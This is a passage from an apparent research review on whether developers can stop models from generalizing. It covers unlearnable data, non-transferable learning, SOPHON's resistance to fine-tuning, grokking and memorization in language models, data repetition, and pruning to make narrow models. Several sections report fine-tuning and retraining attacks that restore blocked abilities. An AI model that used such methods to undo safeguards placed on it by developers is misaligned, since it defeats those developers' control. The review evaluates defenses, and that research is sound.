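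Li and colleagues also developed a method, BAIT, that restores the block. It puts the noise pattern for one class on images of another, such as the ship pattern on a photograph of a dog, and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the image as a ship. The pattern then has to override what the network has already learned about dogs. BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 14%. Accuracy stayed at or below 27% under most levels of image compression, but rose to 68% under the heaviest.

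#### Certified limits

Each new kind of noise has looked effective until someone tried a different training method. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, tried to prove an upper limit on accuracy instead. They train a stand-in network on the protected images, make 1,000 copies with random changes to the weights, and measure how well each copy classifies clean images. They then prove that a high percentile of these results also limits the accuracy of networks centred on somewhat different weights. If the random changes have standard deviation *σ* and the centre moves by at most *η*, the percentile to use is

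*q* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + *η*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *σ* = 0.8 and *η* = 1, this is about the 99.4th percentile. On CIFAR-10, it gave a limit of 13.7%, barely better than guessing.

The guarantee holds, with 90% probability, only for a network whose weights are drawn at random from a region around the stand-in, and an attacker does not choose weights at random. An ordinary network trained on the protected images rose from 12% to 72% accuracy when the researchers trained it further on a fifth of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues got 84% by training a new network on a clean fifth of the images, so an attacker with that much clean data might do better to start again.

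*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims to raise the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have. Training on half of the clean CIFAR-10 images gave 91% accuracy, and adding protected images reduced this to 70%. Unlike the original noise, these examples harm a network that also trains on clean data. But a trainer who could recognize them could avoid the harm by removing them.

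### Non-transferable learning

Unlike unlearnable examples, which change only the data, non-transferable learning changes the training, so the model's developer can use it directly. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to let a model's owner prove ownership and restrict the kinds of data the model works on. They suggest, for example, that a company could train a recommendation system on data from adults and prevent anyone from using it on teenagers.

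The method needs two sets of images, called domains. The network should do well on the permitted domain and badly on the restricted one, even though both contain the same classes of object. Its loss is

*L* = *L*ₚ − min(*β*, *α* × *L*ᵣ × *D*)

- ***L*ₚ** is the network's error on the permitted domain, which training reduces as usual.
- ***L*ᵣ** is its error on the restricted domain. The minus sign means that training increases it.
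- ***D*** measures how far apart the network's internal features are for the two domains. Training increases this too.
- ***α*** scales the second term (0.1 in the experiments), and ***β*** caps it (at 1) so that it can't dominate the loss.

To calculate *D*, the researchers give each pair of images a similarity of e^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their features. Identical features have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. *D* is proportional, up to a cap, to

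(average similarity within the permitted domain) − 2 × (average similarity between domains) + (average similarity within the restricted domain)

If every image had the same features, this would be 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. If each domain formed one tight cluster and the clusters were far apart, it would be 1 − 0 + 1 = 2.

Wang and colleagues included *D* because increasing the error alone might change only the network's final layers. The earlier layers would still compute useful features for restricted images, and someone could restore the ability with a few labelled examples. According to *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), adding *D* to the loss makes the network send restricted images to a separate cluster far from the permitted ones. The network has to tell the two domains apart to do this, so it has learned when to fail, which is closer to suppressing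 an ability than to never having learned it.

When the owner does not know in advance which data to restrict, Wang and colleagues train a second network to generate images that differ from the permitted ones in various ways, and use these as the restricted domain. They aim for a model that works only on data very similar to its training data. This is the closest either line of research comes to blocking generalization everywhere, though the model must still generalize to new images within the permitted domain.

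#### What a common test found

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compared five methods under the same conditions. One was the original, and another was SOPHON, which its designers built to withstand further training. The researchers then tried to restore the blocked ability using 10% of the training images, with 15 attacks of three kinds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections with similar objects but different-looking photographs. The last three columns give accuracy on the restricted domain after the most successful attack of each kind:

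| Method | Permitted domain | Restricted domain | After training on permitted images | After training on labelled restricted images | After training on unlabelled restricted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 66% | – | – | – |
| Original method | 84% | 10% | 44% | 38% | 53% |
| CUTI-domain | 85% | 11% | 61% | 16% | 64% |
| H-NTL | 87% | 10% | 64% | 53% | 42% |
| CUPI-domain | 86% | 11% | 61% | 58% | 44% |
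| SOPHON | 70% | 25% | 60% | 73% | 57% |

Before any attack, four of the five methods reduced accuracy on the restricted domain to about chance and lowered it on the permitted domain by at most four percentage points. This was a far better tradeoff than in any of the arithmetic networks, but it did not hold on harder datasets. On DomainNet, which has images in six styles, ordinary training reached 46% accuracy on the permitted domain, while the five methods ranged from under 1% to 33%.

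None of the blocks survived all the attacks. Some of the most successful attacks used no restricted images. Ordinary training on the permitted domain already gives 66% accuracy on the restricted one, because the two contain the same objects. Undoing the method's special treatment of the restricted domain therefore recovers most of that accuracy from permitted images alone. An attack designed for these models achieved this, but simple retraining on permitted images rarely did, which helps to explain why early evaluations found the method robust.

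The CUTI-domain model reached only 16% after training on labelled images, but 64% after training on unlabelled ones. An attacker who has labels can ignore them, so the low figure probably reflects a poor choice of training method rather than strong resistance. The labelled attacks also reduced the model's permitted accuracy to an average of 30% or less in most settings, which suggests they damaged the model more than they taught it.

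### SOPHON

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that non-transferable learning does not account for what others may do to a released model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a new task). They proposed non-fine-tunable learning, which aims to make fine-tuning on a restricted task take at least as much effort as training a new model. No such method can do more than this, because someone with enough data can always start from scratch.

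SOPHON builds the attack into the training objective:

minimize −(average restricted error after simulated fine-tuning) + *μ* × (average error on the original task)

The number *μ* sets the balance between the block and the model's usefulness. Training alternates between two loops:

- **Fine-tuning suppression.** The developer fine-tunes copies of the model on restricted data for up to 50 rounds. After each round, the developer measures the copy's error on other restricted data. Training then adjusts the original model's weights so that these errors would be higher.
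- **Normal training reinforcement.** The model trains on its original task to recover any performance it has lost.

The goal is a model that improves little on the restricted task under ordinary fine-tuning, because its weights are in a region that is hard to leave.

If the first loop increased the usual cross-entropy loss, training would never settle, because that loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, and 9.2 at 0.01%. Deng and colleagues replaced it with losses that have a definite minimum, one of which is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability.

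SOPHON was tested on seven restricted domains and six types of model, including classifiers and image generators. Fine-tuning a protected model took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. This held for three fine-tuning methods, five optimizers, and a range of learning rates and batch sizes.

A year later, Hong and colleagues found much less resistance in their comparison. Fine-tuning on labelled restricted images, the attack SOPHON was meant to resist, brought it to 73%, the highest of the five methods. SOPHON also had the weakest block before any attack and lost the most accuracy on the permitted domain. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SOPHON, since it allowed at most 50 epochs of initial training and Hong and colleagues say that SOPHON needs an extremely large number. Even so, a block that depends on so much extra training would take a lot of compute in a large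 model, and the simulated attacks evidently did not prepare the tested model for the real ones.

### Differences from language models

Researchers have extended unlearnable examples to speech, image generation and segmentation, which divides an image into its parts (*A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, 2025). Some work also covers text, but much of it concerns classification. For example, *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* includes a test on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

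Blocking generalization is easier in classification because the possible answers are fixed. The developer can attach a noise pattern to each label, or train the network to give every label the same probability. A language model writes open-ended text and can express the same dangerous fact in many different ways, so there is no single label to attach a noise pattern to. A model that gave every word the same probability would be useless on every subject.

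The restricted domain is also clearly marked in these experiments, because each image comes from a known dataset and the datasets differ visibly in style. Dangerous knowledge has no such clear boundary, so pushing the features of dangerous virology away from those of vaccine research, for example, could damage legitimate abilities. Hong and colleagues point out that some defences against harmful fine-tuning of language models already use variants of the non-transferable objective, with harmful requests as the restricted domain. Harmful requests are easier to label than dangerous biological knowledge.

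Unlearnable examples also depend on someone adding a shortcut to nearly every training example. Photo owners add shortcuts because they cannot stop companies from collecting their photos. An AI developer chooses its training data, so filtering that data is simpler. Shortcuts would be more useful in text that the developer publishes and expects others to train on. But those people would probably start from a pretrained language model, and most kinds of noise did not work on pretrained image classifiers.

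## Language models: when generalization appears and what repetition costs

An arithmetic network learns one task by training on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. During the stage called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and it trains on most of that text about once.

These differences make the small-network results hard to apply. A model that reads each document once has little opportunity to enter a memorizing regime. Pretraining also has no equivalent of the held-out half of an addition table, because people train the model to predict tokens but judge it on tasks such as writing code. The model picks up many skills from the same text at different speeds, so there is no single moment of generalization for a developer to prevent.

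### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. To approximate a split between training and held-out examples, the researchers found the shortest phrase in each pair that contains the difference and the words needed to judge it, then searched the training text for that phrase. They treated pairs whose phrase appeared word for word as training examples and the rest as held-out ones.

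On five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs before they did on the unexposed pairs. The lag was longer than random splits of the same size would produce. However, exposed phrases may contain more common words than unexposed ones, and random splits don't control for that.

The delay was also brief. The researchers studied only the first 2,000 training steps and chose tests that would show a change in that time. One other test met their criteria but showed no delay. A developer who stopped training that early would have a model that had barely begun to learn anything else.

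### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*) looked for delays in OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion weights. They examined ten checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at even intervals during training. (This is a different Li from the one who studied pretrained image classifiers.)

They took 10,000 passages from the training text in each of four subjects: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorized from the first checkpoint where the model's loss on it was below a threshold and, from then on, stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each subject so that 20–25% of passages would qualify before the last checkpoint. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint, because the raw model follows instructions poorly, and then tested it on standard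 benchmarks.

Benchmark scores began to climb steadily only after many passages had met the memorization criterion. Mathematics and code required many more memorized passages than commonsense and chemistry questions did.

The researchers then grouped the passages by when they had met the criterion and the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. They paired each group of passages with a group of questions on similar material. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, the answers improved after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. They call this local grokking because each group has its own delay and the model as a whole doesn't improve in a single jump.

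#### What the routing measures track

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, known as experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A passage's pathway is the list of experts that do most of the work on it, layer by layer. Li and colleagues measured pathways in two ways:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one passage's pathway into another's. If one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, that layer adds 1 to the distance.
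- **Pathway consistency** is how smoothly a single passage moves from one layer's experts to the next layer's.

Early in training, nearly all passages took the same route through the model. The routes diverged as the model fitted individual passages. After the loss on a group of passages levelled off, passages on the same subject began to share routes again, but distances between mathematics and code passages did not fall steadily. This suggests that the model was developing common ways to process related material after its training loss had stopped changing. Nanda and colleagues saw something similar in their addition network, which learned its rule long before its held-out errors fell.

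Both measures followed benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 for distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. But these figures come from very few checkpoints, because the researchers excluded those before accuracy began its steady rise. For mathematics, the rank correlation has an absolute value of 0.9487 for both measures, the value four checkpoints with one tie would give. Any two quantities that each drift in one direction over four checkpoints will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

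#### Whether low loss means memorization

A model can predict a passage well because it has stored the passage or because it has learned patterns common to such passages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can level off even on text the model has not yet been trained on, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalization. The lag they report may therefore be between two kinds of generalization, predicting text and answering questions, rather than between memorization and generalization.

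The researchers matched passages to questions by similarity, so they did not show that those passages produced the gains. Grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model starts to answer them correctly also makes the gains look more abrupt, because each group's accuracy is bound to jump at that checkpoint. Muckatira and colleagues add that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining.

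All of this comes from observing one training run, in which nobody tried to lengthen the lag. Even if the lag is real, it gives a developer no good point to stop training, because the model may already have generalized on commonsense questions while it is still in its lag on mathematics.

### Critical data size in language models

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for a training-data threshold in language tasks like the one the efficiency theory predicts for arithmetic. Most of their models had a single layer, and the main task was to label IMDB film reviews or Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking at all, they multiplied the starting weights by 10 and used weak weight decay with no other regularization. Under these conditions, a model fitted its IMDB training reviews but stayed at 50%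 accuracy on new ones, no better than guessing, until about step 350,000. Its accuracy on new reviews then jumped to about 87%.

Their critical data size is the smallest number of training examples a model needs to reach a chosen test accuracy. This definition is looser than the one in the efficiency theory, which compares two circuits, and the transition was also smoother. Models trained on too few IMDB reviews still reached about 67% accuracy. Cutting the Yelp training set of about 352,000 reviews to a tenth of its size reduced accuracy by only about 5%. Models trained on less than the critical data size did worse at the task, but many had not simply memorized their training data.

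Zhu and colleagues also found that wider and deeper models needed more reviews to generalize well, so a developer might in theory block generalization by making a model too large for its data. Larger language models usually learn more from the same text, however, and the researchers suspect that their restricted training setup caused the opposite result.

Song and Ye later found that the smallest arithmetic networks able to learn the whole task had slightly less capacity than they would have needed to memorize the training answers. Their mid-sized networks showed that a network with spare capacity won't necessarily memorize.

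#### Measuring capacity in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the memorization capacity of language models directly. It separates what a model has memorized about particular texts from what it has learned about text in general by counting only the bits the model saves in describing a text beyond those a good general model would save.

To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalize from. The amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the method and the type of network. Song and Ye used the same approach to get their much lower figure for arithmetic transformers, and Morris and colleagues cite another estimate of about 2 bits per weight.

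The researchers then trained models on real text with duplicates removed. The models memorized until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than that, they memorized less of it and predicted new text better. This may be because a model without room to store every text separately has to share information between texts. With very large training sets, the researchers could still get models to complete some training passages word for word, but the models completed unseen passages almost exactly as often, so generalization explains the completions.

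These results support one of Zhu and colleagues' claims, that a larger model needs more text before it shifts away from memorizing. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds a related effect when training repeats data. The penalty for overfitting grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model capacity to unique text.

### Repeating part of the training data

The closest controlled attempt to push language models towards memorizing is *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, by Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical set of runs, the model saw 90% of these tokens once, and the other 10% were copies of a small set of documents. The researchers varied the size of that set but kept the repeated share at 10%, for example by repeating 1% of the data 10 times or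 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

They expressed the damage as effective model size, meaning the size of an ordinarily trained model with the same held-out loss. It was greatest in the middle of the range. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million weights did about as well as one with 400 million. (That is the figure in the abstract. The body of the paper compares it to a model with 340 million.)

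A rough calculation in the paper explains how so little text can do so much damage. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. If memorizing the repeated documents costs the model half its effective size, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorizing even though the model gets worse at everything else. A large set of documents repeated a few times is too much to memorize, and memorizing a tiny set repeated very often uses little of the model's capacity. The damage peaks between these cases, when the model can just memorize the set but needs much of its capacity to do so.

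#### Damage to copying

Repetition harmed the ability to copy earlier patterns far more than other abilities. Language models contain induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. This works on any text, even random tokens, so it is a clear case of a general rule.

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up only 3% of training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count, effective model size fell by a factor of at most 1.15 on ordinary text but by a factor of 3 on copying. A score for how well attention heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token fell by a factor of about 1.5.

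In small models, the damage shows in predictions of individual words. The paragraph mentions the Potters several times. At the last three mentions, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the equivalent model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. (One-layer models copy with a simpler mechanism than induction heads.) Showing a two-layer model trained with half its tokens repeated more copies of the paragraph didn't help at all.

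This is evidence that memorizing can weaken a general mechanism in a language model. But the 800-million-weight model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model half its size, so it had memorized the repeated documents while still generalizing from the rest. A developer who only wanted a weaker model could train one with 400 million weights on the same number of tokens, using half the computation.

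#### Recovery

The researchers also fine-tuned damaged models on Python code, as a rough test of relearning. The remaining damage was a factor of 1.6, compared with training a new model on the code from scratch. The paper gives the starting damage as tenfold in one place, for a model with 50% repeats, and 73-fold in another, for one with 90%, so most of the damage had gone in either case. The models also quickly forgot the documents they had memorized. The experiment measured loss on code, so it doesn't show whether the ability to copy also came back.

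### Later experiments on repetition

Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, which was too much for the small ones and too little for the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, but matched training length to model size. They used 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. Repeats again made up 10% of training.

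At the worst repeat count, held-out loss was only 1.0–4.2% higher than without repeats. But loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a small rise cancels the benefit of a lot of compute. The largest model, with 344 million weights, did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute. The share of compute wasted grew with model size, from 19% for a model with 34 million weights to 33% for the largest. The researchers also found that loss peaked at an intermediate repeat count in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect probably doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

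The worst repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million weights to about 155 at 344 million. Extending the fitted formula to 8 billion weights gives about 7 repeats. Above roughly 60 billion it gives less than one, which is impossible, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against treating the formula as an exact prediction for very large models. The general trend agrees with several earlier studies, reported in *FictionalQA* (2025), which found that larger models need fewer repetitions before they can reproduce their training text.

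A developer could go further and repeat the whole training set. Earlier research that Chudnovsky and colleagues cite found that up to about four passes do almost no harm. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated text loses nearly all its value after a few passes, and that training much longer makes held-out loss rise again. Developers are running short of new text, so they now have a practical reason to study repetition, and that paper looks for ways to reduce the overfitting. Someone who wanted to undo a block based on repetition could use the same methods.

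*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes evidence that repeating training data can either hold a model back or help it. The language model SmolLM2 stopped improving early when its developers repeated its mathematics data about ten times, but another study found that repetition can make some capabilities emerge sooner.

The clearest counterexample is in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on 7-billion-parameter models trained for many passes on small sets of worked reasoning, one of which had only 200 examples. The models were overfitting by the standard measures, yet their accuracy on the tasks that mattered went up. The repetition may have brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining. If so, a developer who repeats a small dataset late in training could strengthen the abilities they meant to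 block.

### Recall and generalization in current systems

Today's strongest models memorize a great deal and generalize very well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Contributors commonly took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search, at an average of under $3 each, and 46 without search.

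One problem requires calculating a quantity from black-hole physics in four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper uses five dimensions. Two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found that paper's formulas and used them unchanged, which is how a system that relied on memorized answers would fail. Astra correctly adapted the calculation to four dimensions.

Many problems also need formulas that the question doesn't supply. Because accuracy changed so little without web access, Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. They cannot rule out that some answers leaked, since some experts had used AI tools on their own problems. Leaks would not explain the cases where Astra disagreed with the expert's solution and was right.

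This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to limit a model by making it memorize more. Memorized documents competed with general mechanisms for limited capacity in Hernandez and colleagues' models, but in Astra a large store of memorized formulas seems to help, because the model can combine them to solve new problems.

### How far from ordinary training

The capacity figure from Morris and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much a developer would have to change. Their example is a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits. A loss of 2.0, the figure in Hernandez and colleagues' calculation, equals 2.9 bits per token, so the model has room for about 10 billion tokens, or one part in 1,500 of its training text.

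| Training of an 8-billion-weight model | Tokens per weight | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The example model | about 1,900 | 15 trillion |
| The standard used by Chudnovsky and colleagues | 20 | 160 billion |
| As much text as fits, at 2.9 bits per token | 1.2 | 10 billion |
| As much text as fits, at 15.6 bits per token | 0.2 | 1.8 billion |

The last row is closer to true memorization. A model that has generalized enough to predict language well needs as little as 2.9 bits per token. A model that knew nothing about language would need up to 15.6 bits to pick out each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the size Hernandez and colleagues used.

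A developer who instead kept all 15 trillion tokens and enlarged the model would need about 12 trillion weights, even at 2.9 bits per token. In either case, the developer would also have to train for many passes over the text, because one pass gives the model little chance to store it.

Even this might not block the most common rules. Muckatira and colleagues trained their largest model on only about 1.5 tokens per weight, close to the limit in the third row. It could already apply rules of grammar to phrases that weren't in its training data, much as Howe's small networks did with an artificial grammar. A developer would have to stop a model from learning such rules on its first pass through the text, and neither a smaller dataset nor later repetition does that.

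## Whether useful skills survive when broad training is withheld

A language model that could not generalize at all would be of little use. A developer could instead let a model generalize on one useful task, such as writing code, and withhold the training that would make it competent at everything else. This works only if the model can learn the useful task without that broader training.

### A skill that depends on simpler ones

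Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task on which narrow training fails. A network receives a string of bits (1s and 0s) and has to compute whether the number of 1s at certain positions is even or odd, a property called parity. Control bits at the start of the string determine which positions count, but the network has to learn these positions from examples.

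Here is a small version with two control bits, followed by the nine task bits 011010110:

| Control bits | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 9 | 1, 1, 0 | even |
| 01 | 1, 4, 7 | 0, 0, 1 | odd |
| 11 | all six | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | odd |

The task is simple when one control bit is on and composite when both are on. A network can solve the composite task by counting the 1s at all six positions or by combining the answers to the two simple tasks, which works because an even number plus an odd number is odd.

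The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each simple task depended on four task bits, so the composite task with all four control bits on depended on 16. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 of 40 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. When they trained networks on the composite task alone, none of 40 learned it within the same limit, even though every sample was composite, compared with one in five in the mixed training.

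Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 correct positions still gets only half its answers right. Training therefore provides almost no useful signal until the network has found all 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that trains on the simple tasks can find each group of four separately, and then only has to combine four answers to solve the composite task. The simple tasks act as a curriculum, even though all the samples are mixed together, because the network learns them first.

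Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the larger network's number of weights didn't help. But even one-layer networks learned the composite task faster when they were also trained on the simple tasks, so the simple tasks must help in some other way too.

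Withholding the simple tasks blocked the composite skill, but it left a network that could do nothing useful. This outcome is closer to what Liu and colleagues called confusion than to memorization. The networks that failed had not memorized their training data, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible strings of task bits, so almost no string came up twice and there was no fixed set of examples to store.

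A developer might try to use this effect by withholding the components of a dangerous skill. But components such as arithmetic or reading a diagram are probably also part of skills that people want.

### Evidence from other tasks

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong such effects are in real training. They point out that many narrow systems train well on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from broad text data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes through training and design specific to that task. These systems, like chess programs, still generalize within their domains.

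A separate series of experiments found that unrelated tasks can help as well. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to infer a hidden function from a series of examples and apply it to a new input. In two of the six tasks, the function was the parity of two or three bits out of ten. The other four were kinds of regression, which means fitting a formula to numbers. The table shows the average number of training steps needed to learn a task, depending on how many tasks the researchers trained together:

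| Tasks trained together | Parity of two bits | Parity of three bits | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 | 41,100 |
| 2 | 43,900 | 82,600 | 15,800 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 14,900 | 5,800 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 |

The six tasks shared each batch equally, so 3,000 steps of training on all six included only as much two-bit parity as 500 steps of training on it alone. The network trained on all six still learned two-bit parity, while a network trained only on that task had not learned it after a million steps. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a structure the tasks share, which a network learns faster from varied examples. They describe the effect as a tendency, not a law. One task, based on randomly generated artificial languages, sped up learning of the others when added to the mixture, but networks learned it no faster there than alone.

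Real language models also tend to learn component skills first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights through training. They tested 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models mostly learned the composite tasks after their components, and the order was similar across models. This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment because nobody withheld a component. A two-step task is usually harder than either step, so models would tend to learn it later even if practising the steps separately didn't help.

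### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then remove what the skill does not need. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network on two composite parity tasks and their components, then tried to remove one composite task while keeping the other. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, then pruned the least important neurons first. This did not separate the tasks cleanly, because some neurons mattered for both. Even when they pruned as heavily as the wanted task allowed, a little further training often restored some performance on the unwanted one. The overlap varied a lot with the random seed, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task completely.

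They got a better result by first training the network further on the wanted task with a sparsity penalty:

penalty = λ × (sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4, for example, contributes 5 to the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls less as the weights shrink, but this penalty pulls on a neuron equally hard however small its weights are. It therefore pushes neurons that the wanted task doesn't need almost to zero. In the network Michaud and colleagues show, they could then prune more heavily without losing the wanted task, and could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. However, their recovery training was brief, so this was a mild test of relearning.

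#### Digits and Python

The researchers next compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation from a larger one. The narrow task was to recognize only even handwritten digits, with a target accuracy of 97%. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each. At a given size, pruned networks reached the target with fewer training examples than networks made by the other two methods. Pruned networks could also be smaller, since the other methods did not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

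For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, then trained it further on Python to recover its performance. This took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or by distillation. However, the method requires an existing general model, and the comparison doesn't count the text originally used to train Llama.

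What they deleted also mattered surprisingly little. After enough recovery training, a model with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as one that had lost the parts least important for Python. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model reached the original's loss of about 1.3 at step 5,365, when the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301. This suggests that Llama's Python skills are not in a separate set of neurons, or at least not one that this method can find. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned digit and language models could still do, so these experiments can't show whether pruning blocked any other skills.

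#### What a coding specialist loses

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) did measure some of the loss, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like OLMoE, with 256 experts in each layer. Jha ran the model on text that was 70% coding, recorded how much each expert contributed, and deleted the half that contributed least. The model's score on one set of programming problems was essentially unchanged, at 89.6% compared with 89.0%, but on another it fell from 77.2% to 72.8%.

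The damage outside coding was much larger. Perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the model became worse at predicting ordinary conversation. The increase doesn't show which abilities the model lost or whether any of them were dangerous.

Jha also tried keeping the most specialized experts, those that contributed much more to coding than to general text. This is close to what a developer would want from a selective block. The resulting model solved only 20% of the first set of problems, compared with 31% when Jha deleted half of the experts at random. The experts that contribute equally to everything turned out to be essential for coding too, because they handle things like syntax and formatting.

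Much of the lost general ability was also easy to restore. When Jha kept only a quarter of the experts, general perplexity rose to 30.9. Jha then fine-tuned this model for less than three hours on 1,863 of the original model's answers, mostly to coding prompts. General perplexity fell to 9.4, although the training was meant to repair the model's coding.

Translation seems easier to isolate. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) removed half the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, and its average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three-quarters removed and brief retraining, it scored 0.902. They chose which experts to remove using German, Japanese, Egyptian Arabic and Bengali, but the pruned model also translated Russian, Spanish and Mandarin well, so the remaining experts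 hold a general translation ability. The study did not test other abilities.

There is no standard method for removing experts. The method that worked best on Jha's Qwen model lowered a Gemma model's performance by 16.5 percentage points when it removed half the experts. Another method barely harmed Gemma but ruined the Qwen model when it removed three-quarters of the experts. A developer would have to test which skills each new model kept and lost.

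### Confining memorized text to chosen neurons

Pruning would work better if training put different kinds of learning in different parts of the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to arrange this in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to delete memorized text, for privacy and copyright reasons, while keeping the model's general ability. That is the reverse of blocking generalization, but both aims require separating memorization from general ability.

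Ghosal and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times each. The model memorized the repeated stories. The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible and switched them off, but this also made the model worse at predicting new stories. Memorized sequences of random tokens were easier to remove. They conclude that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorized content separate.

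#### Why strict separation failed

The simplest remedy is to divide the neurons into two groups before training. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only the memorization neurons and let all other text change only the general neurons. This caused two problems:

- **The general neurons learned less.** Repeated stories also contain useful information about language, but the general neurons could not learn from them. The model was worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons switched on.
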